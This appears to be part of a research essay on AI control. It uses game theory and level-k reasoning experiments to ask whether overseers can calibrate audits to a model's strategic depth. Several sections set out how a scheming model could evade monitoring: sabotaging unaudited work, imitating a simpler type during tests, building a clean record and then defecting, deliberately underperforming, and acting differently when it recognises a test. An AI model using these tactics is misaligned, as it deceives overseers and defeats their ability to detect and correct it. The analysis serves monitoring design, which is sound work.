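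In practice, copies of a model work on different tasks with different histories, which should make them less alike than 20 runs of one prompt. These experiments didn't measure how much less. When Teo pooled guesses from differently configured models, their relative spread rose from 0.109 for a single configuration to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

Using models from several companies may help less than expected. In the betting games, models of similar ability agreed more often than other pairs did, even after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for company. Models from the same company agreed no more often than models from different companies. If an overseer replaces half the copies of a model with an equally capable one from another company, both halves could still make the same move.

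Shared behaviour helps the overseer in one way, because catching one copy reveals what the others are doing. In the example with 20 copies that all choose alike, suppose the overseer audits B for one copy and A for the other 19. If the copies all sabotage B, that single audit exposes them. Auditing B for one copy raises the expected loss in that round from 4 to 6.2, because that copy will usually sabotage A. But an overseer who always audits A would never learn that all 20 copies had moved to B.

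## Whether depth in games predicts depth under monitoring

Suppose an overseer has tested a model in enough situations to conclude that it usually plays guessing games like a level-2 player. To use this result in a protocol, the overseer has to assume that level 2 is about the limit of the model's reasoning, and that the model will reason to about the same depth in real audits. Experiments with people give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

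### Ability or belief

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, kept the two-thirds game the same and varied the opponents. Students played in groups of eight for $10. Some played against fellow students, some against seven economics graduate students trained in such games, and some against seven computers that picked numbers at random.

Against the computers, one step of reasoning is enough to reach the right guess of about 32, and 49% of students guessed between 30 and 37. Against fellow students, 25% guessed in that range, and against the graduate students, 20% did. 10% guessed below 1 against the graduate students, and nobody did against fellow students.

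Another 54 students wrote down eight guesses in one sitting, one for each possible mix of computers and graduate students. Three of the eight mixes show the pattern:

| Opponents | Average guess | Fitted τ | Implied share at level 4 or above | Average guess of the responsive students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 computers | 38.6 | 0.81 | 1% | 34.3 |
| 4 computers, 3 graduates | 34.3 | 1.22 | 4% | 26.8 |
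| 7 graduates | 30.8 | 1.62 | 8% | 16.2 |

The fourth column is again calculated by assuming a Poisson distribution with that τ. Under that assumption, the chance of meeting at least one level-4 reasoner among 20 opponents rises from 17% in the top row to 82% in the bottom row, even though both rows cover the same 54 people.

The last column covers the 43% of students whose guesses only fell as graduates replaced computers as their opponents. These students went from about level 1 to nearly level 3. Another 44% changed their guesses erratically and averaged about 45 whoever they faced. A low average level can therefore come from people who can't reason about their opponents or from people who see no need to, and τ doesn't distinguish the two.

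How many steps ahead people reason also varies with the stakes and the opponent. Alaoui and Penta had 120 students in Barcelona play their version of the 11–20 game. When the bonus for naming exactly one less than the opponent rose from 20 tokens (€1) to 80 (€4), students named lower numbers, which take more steps to reach. They also divided the students, either by degree subject or by score on a half-hour test of logic and game puzzles, and told them which group each opponent came from. Both groups named lower numbers against the maths-and-science students and the high scorers, whom they evidently took to be the stronger players.

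Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, used a tutorial to test whether beliefs alone could explain these results, with ability hardly mattering. After the first games, they explained to 80 of the students how best responses lead down to 11, but didn't tell them how people actually play. The students then played against opponents who hadn't had the tutorial. If only their beliefs about these opponents had held them back before, the tutorial should not have changed how they played.

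After the tutorial, students facing opponents from their own group named lower numbers, by an average of 0.71 in the stronger group and 0.85 in the weaker group. When the weaker group faced the stronger one, the weaker group's numbers fell by 1.92. So ability had limited how far at least some students reasoned. But the tutorial made no significant difference when the stronger group faced the weaker one, as one would expect if the stronger students could already reason further than they thought worthwhile.

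The tutorial named 11 as the choice of "infinitely sophisticated and rational players", which may have drawn students toward low numbers without deepening their understanding. If that were the whole explanation, though, the stronger group should have chosen lower numbers against the weaker group too.

A model that plays at level 2 may have reached its limit, or it may think that its opponent stops at level 1. A low observed level is therefore only a lower bound on the model's capacity, and it isn't even that if the model reached its answer by luck or recall.

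Asking players what they believe helps less than one might hope. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* uses choices and stated beliefs together to classify 394 students. Each chose one of ten complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. They played 25 of these games and stated their beliefs in the first and the last:

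| Choice and beliefs fit | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Only level 1 | 15% | 8% |
| Only level 2 | 20% | 33% |
| Both levels | 35% | 26% |
| Neither level | 31% | 34% |

Even with the beliefs available, the method gave a unique level to only 35% of students in the first game and 40% in the last. These figures also depend on how much error the analysis allows, and the figures reported use the tolerance that classified the most people. The analysis leaves out levels above 2, so it couldn't have found anyone's upper limit. The shift toward level 2 suggests that experience deepens reasoning, which matters for a model that an overseer tests once and then deploys for months.

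### From one game to another

Even if the overseer has settled what limits the model in one game, the result is useful only if it carries over to other tasks. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested for such carryover with 116 students and ten games from two families. Six were guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed. The other four were new "undercutting" games, in which a player wins $10 from the other by picking a number exactly one lower. In one version, the numbers run from 1 to 7, and 4 also beats any higher number. A level-1 player picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and deeper reasoners pick 1, the equilibrium choice.

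| Comparison | Students with the same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| One family against the other | 27% | 29% |

Levels were fairly stable among the undercutting games and close to random among the guessing games. The correlation between the families was 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. This isn't evidence of even a weak link, because the measure can't be negative and unrelated levels would produce about 0.18 by chance in a sample of this size.

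Students' levels in the undercutting games poorly predicted their levels in the guessing games. Of the 41 students classified as equilibrium players in the undercutting games, 24% were classified the same way in the guessing games. Of the 33 classified as level 1, 36% were classified as equilibrium players in the guessing games. When one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, the order reversed in the guessing games slightly more often than it held.

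Part of this may be measurement error. Only 14% of the guesses matched a level's prediction exactly, so a statistical procedure had to assign a level to the rest, and Georganas and colleagues point out that it tends to label random guesses as level 1. Noisy labels would weaken any real correlation.

Differences in preparation may explain the poor match. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, 49% of guesses matched exactly, but their subjects first had to pass a test in which they calculated best responses for themselves and their partners. Georganas and colleagues gave shorter instructions and no test. They suspect that the longer preparation prompted people to think in levels. The equivalent for a language model would be a prompt that explains best responses. Two laboratories could then report different depths for the same model because they worded their instructions differently.

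Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, tested whether players reason at a consistent depth without first estimating anyone's level. They changed one player's payoffs at a time. A level-1 player doesn't think about the rival's reasoning, so it responds only to changes in its own payoffs. In three of their five classes of games, changing a player's own payoffs doesn't change its best reply to any given move. A level-2 player in those games therefore responds only to changes in the rival's payoffs, because those alter what a level-1 rival would do.

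Only about 20% of people clearly followed either pattern within a class of four closely related games, and almost nobody followed the same one in all three classes. A statistical model that allowed for noisy choices showed a little more consistency, but it still classified 89% of people as switching levels, about half of them from one game to the next and half from one class to another.

In the same experiment, Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four classes of games, and it predicted the overall distribution of choices in the fifth class well. Individuals moved between levels, but the mix of levels in the group stayed about the same. A defender facing many people can use that stability, but an overseer of a single AI model can't average over a group. The overseer would have to test the model on many kinds of task and treat the spread in its results as uncertainty about the next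 one. That spread can be large, as it was for o1-preview.

General ability is an unreliable substitute for a direct measurement of strategic depth. Georganas and colleagues gave their students IQ questions, a memory test and three other short tests, and the scores mostly didn't predict the students' levels. But Cooper and colleagues found that people who did better on visual puzzles were more likely to use higher levels, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma study found a similar link. An overseer who estimates a model's strategic depth from an index of general benchmarks is therefore relying on a relationship that has appeared in only some experiments.

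*Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games* finds no correlation between how sophisticated people are when they first play a game and how sophisticated they are after seeing their opponents' past behaviour. A one-off test may therefore be a poor guide to how strategically a model will reason after it has seen months of audits.

### What a game supplies

In nearly all these experiments, the player knew that it was in a game, who the other players were and the payoff for each outcome. A monitored model may have to find out that someone is checking its work, work out which parts they check, choose a response and then carry out a plan over many steps. Most game scores measure only the choice of response.

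Suppose a model notices the monitoring in 60% of situations, infers the policy correctly in 50%, picks the best response in 95% and completes the plan in 50%. If these successes are independent, it gets through all four stages in

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 14%

of situations, far below its game score of 95%. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the same situations are easy at every stage, the figure could be as high as 50%, and if different situations cause trouble at different stages, it could be close to zero. An overseer who measured each stage separately would still need to test them together. A leaked policy supplies the first two stages and raises the independent figure from 14% to about 48%.

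Some of the stages may take little strategic depth. Suppose the model can see whether the overseer audits A or B each time, and has to infer whether the overseer always audits A or follows the maximin policy, which audits A 75% of the time. Under the maximin policy, 11 audits in a row would all be of A only 4% of the time, so a run that long is good evidence that the overseer always audits A. Distinguishing "always" from "90% of the time" with similar confidence takes 29 audits. The model needs memory and a view of past audits to make these inferences, and an overseer can restrict both.

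The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested differed widely in how often they wrote about the other side's thinking unprompted, but they knew they had an opponent. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR investigated OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during a cybersecurity evaluation, and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. If that is right, an overseer shouldn't assume that agents will wait to be told the rules.

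Measurement is especially difficult when a model notices tests. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 80% of tests and 30% of ordinary tasks. It then misbehaves in 20% of tests and 70% of ordinary tasks, so the tests understate the problem by a factor of 3.5. If it also suspected a test in 80% of ordinary tasks, the tests would be accurate. The bias depends on how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary tasks. A benchmark that counted only how many tests a model recognized would omit how often it suspects a test during ordinary tasks, which an overseer also needs to know.

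### Reasoning that leaves no text

Overseers can read what a model writes while it works through a problem. But a model also computes before it produces each word, and any steps it completes then leave no text to read.

A tester can measure unwritten reasoning by demanding an immediate answer, raising the number of steps the answer requires, and comparing the results with those from a model that may write out its reasoning first. The ring game would suit this test if the tester drew new payoffs for each trial. The existing game always has the same ten answers, so a model that had memorized them could answer correctly without reasoning.

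Short chains are a poor guide to long ones. If a model gets each unwritten step right with probability r, it gets a chain of k steps right with probability r^k:

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Small differences in single-step accuracy compound, so a model that scores 99% on single steps succeeds over ten steps more than twice as often as one that scores 90%. The formula may also be wrong to predict a gradual decline. Current language models do a roughly fixed amount of computation per word, so accuracy could hold up for several steps and then collapse. Only a test with long chains would reveal this.

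If a model could take only a few reasoning steps without writing them down, an overseer would have less reason to worry about long plans, and perhaps about a model that has to infer the audit policy. This limit would help much less if the policy leaked, because finding the best response to "always audit A" takes only one step.

### What a test would have to measure

A test meant to inform a protocol should vary the opponents and the stakes, and report the model's maximum depth of reasoning as well as its average. It should also include a version of Alaoui and Penta's tutorial, in which the tester explains the game without giving new facts about the opponent, then runs the test again. A large change would mean the first score reflected a lack of understanding, which better prompts or further training might remove. If the score stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the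 model may have already understood the game or may have learned nothing from the explanation.

The tasks should come from several unrelated families, at least one of them close to the work the model will do. Before relying on scores from one family, the overseer should check across a number of models that those scores predict behaviour in another. Some runs should state the audit policy and others should leave the model to discover it, because the difference in behaviour between the two shows how much protection secrecy gives. Testers should also run the same tasks with and without written reasoning.

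The most useful test would measure the quantity the protocol depends on, which is often not a reasoning level. In the audit game, the overseer needs to know how often a model that doesn't know the policy would sabotage A. If the policy is certain to stay secret, always auditing A beats the maximin policy whenever that share is above 25%. Suppose the model chooses A in 8 of 10 sufficiently different test situations, and behaves in tests as it would at work. If the true share were 25%, a result at least that high would occur only about once in 2,400 sets of tests, so ten situations are enough to choose between the two policies.

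If there is an even chance that the model knows the policy, the share has to be above 50%. A true share of 50% would produce 8 or more out of 10 about 5% of the time, so a result of 8 out of 10 leaves some doubt. It would produce 16 or more out of 20 about 0.6% of the time.

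## Whether a deeper reasoner can pass for a simpler one

Ten test situations can be enough to choose an audit policy, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. A model that knows people will use its test behaviour to decide how closely to watch it has a reason to behave differently in tests. This is probably the most serious objection to a calibrated assumption, because more tests and better statistics don't help if the model chooses its behaviour to influence the results.

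Players can seem to reason less deeply than they can without meaning to, as in Alaoui and Penta's number game. In type imitation, a player deliberately behaves as a different kind of player would, so that the other side plans for the wrong opponent.

### Acting as another type

In another version of the audit game with two kinds of work, the overseer loses 1 if it misses sabotage in either A or B. The model gains 3 from missed sabotage in A, 1 from missed sabotage in B, and nothing if an audit catches it. Gan, Guo and colleagues use these payoffs for a guard with two targets in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. An overseer who knows the model's payoffs sends 75% of audits to A. The model then gains 0.75 on average from sabotaging either kind of work, so auditing A very slightly less makes it choose A. Its sabotage succeeds about a quarter of the time, and the overseer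 loses about 0.25 on average.

Suppose the overseer knows only that the model's gain in A is either 3 or 1, and can run a trial with 60% of audits on A. In the trial, a model that gains 3 in A does best by sabotaging A (1.2 on average, against 0.6 in B), and a model that gains 1 does best by sabotaging B (0.6 against 0.4). The choice reveals the model's type if the model chooses truthfully, but a model that gains 3 can sabotage B during the trial. The overseer then concludes that the model gains equally from A and B, and splits its audits evenly. The model then sabotages A for an average gain of 1.5, twice what it would have got by being truthful. The overseer's loss also doubles, to 0.5. Sabotaging A doesn't expose the deception, because a model that really gained 1 from each would be indifferent between them under an even split.

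The even split is also the maximin policy. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games, an attacker who can imitate any payoffs does best by leading the defender to this policy, whatever the attacker really wants. Nguyen and Xu (2019) prove the same in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. Usually the attacker does this by acting as if its gains were exactly the defender's losses. After learning about its opponent, the defender ends up with a policy it could have computed without any data.

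In Nguyen and Xu's example with three targets, a truthful attacker faces equal protection on all three, and each side gets an average payoff of 1/3. A deceptive attacker gets the defender to remove all protection from the third target, which raises the attacker's payoff to 1 and cuts the defender's to 0.

A deeper reasoner that never stops imitating a simpler one can cancel everything calibration gained over worst-case planning, but it can't make calibration the worse choice. An overseer who has correctly learned how a model behaves picks the policy that does best against that behaviour. The maximin policy is always available, and its guarantee holds against any behaviour, so the overseer can't do worse than that guarantee.

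In the original audit game, where the model's gain is exactly the overseer's loss, the model gains nothing from consistent imitation. Even if it shows the overseer the most damaging pattern, making a quarter of its attempts on A, it gets 0.75, the same as against the maximin policy. Nguyen and Xu show that truthful play is optimal in every zero-sum security game.

All these results assume that the attacker never stops pretending. A model could instead sabotage A in every test and B afterwards. An overseer who always audits A would then lose 1 per attempt, more than the maximin loss of 0.75. Gan, Guo and colleagues exclude this case because a change in behaviour would alert the defender. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) leaves it to future work. This case matters most for AI models, and a cap on exploitability helps because it limits the loss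 after the switch.

### Posing as a careless opponent

The attackers so far lied about what they wanted. An attacker can also hide how well it reasons. In an example from Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, a defender can protect one of two targets:

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects target 1 | Defender 10, attacker 1 | Defender −100, attacker 0 |
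| Defender protects target 2 | Defender −20, attacker 10 | Defender 1, attacker −1 |

Against a rational attacker, the defender should always protect target 1. The attacker still attacks it, because it gets 1 for doing so and 0 for attacking target 2, and the defender gets 10. But if the attacker has been choosing targets at random, protecting target 1 would lead to a very large loss for the defender half the time, so the defender protects target 2. If the attacker keeps choosing at random, it averages 4.5 and the defender averages −9.5.

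Even this is better for the defender than its maximin guarantee of about −15.2. If the attacker then stops pretending and always attacks target 1, the defender gets −20.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues describe attackers by λ, the precision parameter in the quantal response model, and let a perfectly rational attacker imitate any value of it. In randomly generated games, attackers chose to look imprecise when defenders trusted the data. The attackers gained less from this as the games came closer to zero-sum.

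A deceptive attacker can mislead a defender while controlling only part of the data. Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, mixed the attacks of a rational attacker with those of a less strategic one, and had the defender fit a single λ to the whole set. When the rational attacker played truthfully, the estimate rose with its share of the attacks. When it played deceptively, it pushed the estimate down to a very low value. It gained more from deception when the other attacker was less strategic. An overseer who pools the records of several models could likewise underestimate a strategic model hiding among careless ones. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, study attackers who spread the manipulation over several rounds.

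### When the losses are large

A leader's average loss from deception depends on which follower types it considers possible. Gan, Xu and colleagues found that in random games, a leader who trusted a deceptive follower usually did almost as well as against a truthful one. They suggest that deception by some types harms the leader, but this is offset by deception that happens to help. The losses grew with the number of possible types, and they also constructed games in which a leader who ignores deception loses almost everything.

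Gan, Guo and colleagues also found small losses in random security games. But when they added a possible attacker type whose gains exactly equal the defender's losses, the other types had a reason to imitate it, and the losses became large. This is a problem for overseers, because they can hardly rule out a model that wants to do as much damage as possible.

Nguyen and Xu also report significant losses. In their simulations, attackers gained more when they could misstate their payoffs by larger amounts or for more of the targets.

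Imitation can even help the defender. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player commits first. If the second player acts as if it prefers mutual cooperation, the first can safely cooperate, and each loses 1 instead of 2. Similarly, a scheming model that imitated an honest one for as long as anyone used it would do no harm.

### Rules that allow for imitation

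In the 60% trial, the overseer in effect let the model choose its own audit policy. Gan, Xu and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a rule assigning a policy to each apparent type. They assume that attackers will imitate whichever type gets them the best result.

For the model that gains either 3 or 1 from A, the rule could be to audit A 75% of the time if the model appears to gain 3, and 51% of the time if it appears to gain 1. At 51%, a model that really gained 1 would sabotage B. An imitator has to do the same to keep up the act, and gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it gets by revealing its type. If the two types are equally likely, the overseer's average losses are:

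| Overseer's approach | Model gains 3 in A | Model gains 1 in A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the type | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Trusts the trial | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uses an even split for both types | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commits to the rule | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Moving one audit in a hundred from B to A recovers nearly all the value of knowing the model's type. For this to work, the overseer must follow the rule after the trial, even though an even split then looks slightly better against a model that appears to gain 1. The model must also know that the overseer will follow the rule.

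Nguyen, Vu and colleagues apply the same idea to apparent rationality. They divide the values of λ into intervals and assign one defence to each. Against a fixed defence, a more precise attacker always gets a higher payoff, so an imitator has no reason to look less precise than the top of its interval. The defender can then discourage attackers from imitating an interval by assigning it a defence that keeps their payoff low. In their simulations, this left attackers with little to gain by seeming careless. Attackers imitated a λ close to 10, the highest value allowed, and the defender's losses fell greatly.

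Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard in general games, though it is manageable when there are few types. Gan, Guo and colleagues give a fast algorithm for security games with a finite list of types. When the defender can't list the types, they suggest adding noise. The defender's policy often leaves the attacker with several equally good targets, and the defender can steer it toward one of them with small adjustments. Choosing that target at random makes no difference to a truthful attacker, but it does to an imitator, because the targets are equally good only for the type it is imitating.

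None of these rules stops a model from giving up the pretense later. Suppose the model passes for one that gains 1, the overseer audits A 51% of the time, and the model then starts to sabotage A. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.49. The first attempt that an audit catches exposes the model, since a model that really gained 1 would have left A alone. On average, about one attempt (0.49/0.51) succeeds before one is caught. Whether the overseer can accept this depends on how much harm one success does.

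### Opponents that a shallow player can't represent

A rule that maps types to policies works only if the defender's list of types includes the true one. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies players whose lists cannot include an opponent who reasons more deeply than they do. Each player has beliefs about the other, which may include the other's beliefs about it, but only to a fixed depth. To represent a deeper opponent, a player would have to represent someone who models all of its reasoning, including its attempt to represent that opponent. Its beliefs would then have to contain themselves, which a finite hierarchy doesn't allow.

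Even if such a player updates its beliefs perfectly, it will always mistake a deeper opponent's moves for those of some shallower one, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the types the player already considers possible.

Alon and colleagues simulated this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit as offered. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other wants to keep at least a certain amount, opens with an offer near zero and raises it after each refusal. The receiver should refuse low offers from the second kind, to push them up, but accept whatever a random sender offers, because refusing doesn't change its later offers.

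A deeper sender, which can simulate the receiver's reasoning, takes advantage of this. It opens with a fairly high offer that the second kind would rarely make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and stops refusing, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much it insisted on keeping, and the receiver never stopped believing that the sender was random.

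The receiver misses the change because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. Any particular sequence of 12 offers, including the same low offer 12 times, has probability (1/11)^12. A long run of low offers therefore counts no more against the random sender than any other sequence of the same length.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Even without understanding the deeper sender, the receiver can notice that none of the senders it knows would be likely to produce what it sees. Alon and colleagues add two checks. The first simulates offers from each known type of sender and tests whether the real sequence is about as repetitive as the simulated ones, using a standard file-compression program to see how far each sequence shrinks. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would have earned from each type.

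The earnings check can be powerful. Twelve offers from a random sender should total about 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If a sender opens with 0.5 and then offers 0.1 eleven times, the total is 1.6, about four standard deviations below the expected total.

When no known type passes both checks, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game it refuses every later offer, which reduces both players' earnings. The deeper sender can predict this, so the threat alone changes its behaviour. With the checks in place, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

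Alon and colleagues assume that the deeper sender knows exactly how the checks work. It still poses as random, but to pass the checks it has to vary its offers and give the receiver enough to keep the total plausible. This forces it to behave more like a random sender, so knowing the checks doesn't restore its full advantage. But it can stay just within the limits, and it learns a more elaborate deception in the process.

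Strict settings also caused false alarms. A genuinely random sender sometimes produced an odd sequence, and the receiver then refused offers it should have taken. Some settings also more than halved the receiver's earnings against a deceptive sender, because they ended the game early. No single setting was best against every sender.

Alon and colleagues studied a zero-sum game in which a player who could bluff shallower reasoners faced a deeper one who saw through the bluff. The bluffer lost 2 per round and attributed its losses to chance. When it was given a check for untypical behaviour by its opponent, it recognized that it didn't understand the opponent and switched to maximin, the natural defensive policy in a zero-sum game. Both players then got 0.

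### Applying the check to audits

Unlike these simulated players, overseers aren't confined to a fixed depth of reasoning, so they can at least consider that a model might reason more deeply than they do. But a statistical model with levels 0 to 4 will assign every AI model to one of those levels, however deeply it reasons. Alon and colleagues suggest applying a similar check to what a language model writes, but they report no test of this.

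The earnings check is harder to use in monitoring because an overseer doesn't see its losses right away. An overseer who always audits A would probably take clean audits as a sign of honesty, even if the model had moved its sabotage to B. Audits of B can reveal that move, though they seem wasted against the opponent the overseer expects. If 10% of audits go to B, the overseer will eventually catch an attempt there, but on average nine will get through first. Under the maximin policy, which sends 25% of audits to B, the average falls to three.

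False alarms also add up. Suppose a weekly check wrongly flags an honest model 1% of the time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^52 = 41%

If the overseer reacted as the simulated receiver does and refused all further work, it would lose two in five honest models every year. A milder response, such as moving to the maximin policy while people investigate, makes a sensitive check practical but is also a weaker threat.

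### Models that recognize tests

Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently in tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes recognized when it was being tested, and that year the independent evaluator Apollo Research reported that some models had deliberately underperformed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

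These findings don't establish type imitation in the full sense, in which a player changes its behaviour because of what the other side will conclude. A model could behave better in tests because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. In either case, an overseer who relies on the test results will underestimate the danger, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model is imitating strategically, a rule fixed in advance can remove the incentive to do so. Such a rule won't change a trained habit, which the overseer has to find by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in deployment.

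Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for calibration because it can only make a model's reasoning look shallower than it is. A model can't easily fake a high score on the ring game with fresh payoffs, but any model that can follow instructions can give wrong answers. Evidence that a model reasons deeply is therefore much more trustworthy than evidence that it doesn't.

### What imitation costs

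The loss from imitating a simpler reasoner, which supporters of calibration can cite in their defence, deters a model only if its trial is long compared with its deployment, and most AI models work for far longer than anyone tests them. In the trial with 60% of audits on A, a model that gained 3 from A gave up 0.6 per round by sabotaging B instead. Afterwards it gained an extra 0.75 per round from the lighter auditing of A. Eight rounds of deployment would therefore make up for ten rounds of pretence.

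A deeper reasoner may lose nothing by passing for a simpler one. Sabotage in a simulated environment achieves nothing, so a model that recognizes the simulation gives up nothing by behaving well. Evidence from real work is harder to fake, because good behaviour there can mean passing up a real gain.

Even in real work, a model loses nothing by behaving well while audits are frequent enough to deter misbehaviour. In the earlier example where an audit costs 1, auditing 51% of tasks is enough to keep a rational model honest. If the overseer rewards a long clean record by ending the audits, a scheming model can build up that record and then gain 1 per task. A clean record can therefore justify cutting audits from 100% of tasks to 51%, but not ending them. Keeping audits at 51% means a rational model gains nothing by waiting, but it costs the overseer 0.51 per task for as long as the model is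 in use, even if the model is honest.

Consistently behaving like a simpler reasoner is a stronger obstacle, at least in large deployments. Suppose a model slips in one task in 1,000, and the overseer audits 5% of tasks and would recognize a slip in any of them. Over 10,000 tasks the model slips about ten times, and the overseer has a 39% chance of seeing at least one slip. Over 100,000 tasks the chance is above 99%. But the model doesn't have to keep up the pretense that long if it needs only a single well-chosen act to achieve its goal.

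The last reply is that imitating a simpler reasoner requires the very depth being hidden. To do it deliberately, a model has to know how the simpler reasoner would behave, predict what the overseer will infer, and foresee that the resulting policy will suit it better. A model that can't do this can't fake its results in this way, so an overseer could safely believe a low score from it. But the overseer would first need to know whether the model can do this. Some useful imitations also take little depth, since "behave well whenever this looks like a test" requires only one step of reasoning.

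An overseer can partly avoid this circularity by using evidence that the model doesn't control. Developers know how much computing power they used to train a model and how earlier models scored. If the trend predicts 172 on a benchmark index and the model scores 150, either the training went badly or the model held back, and both are reasons to investigate. The same kind of check protected the receiver in the ultimatum game, and it has the same weakness here, because a model that held back by only 3 or 4 points would look like an ordinary release.
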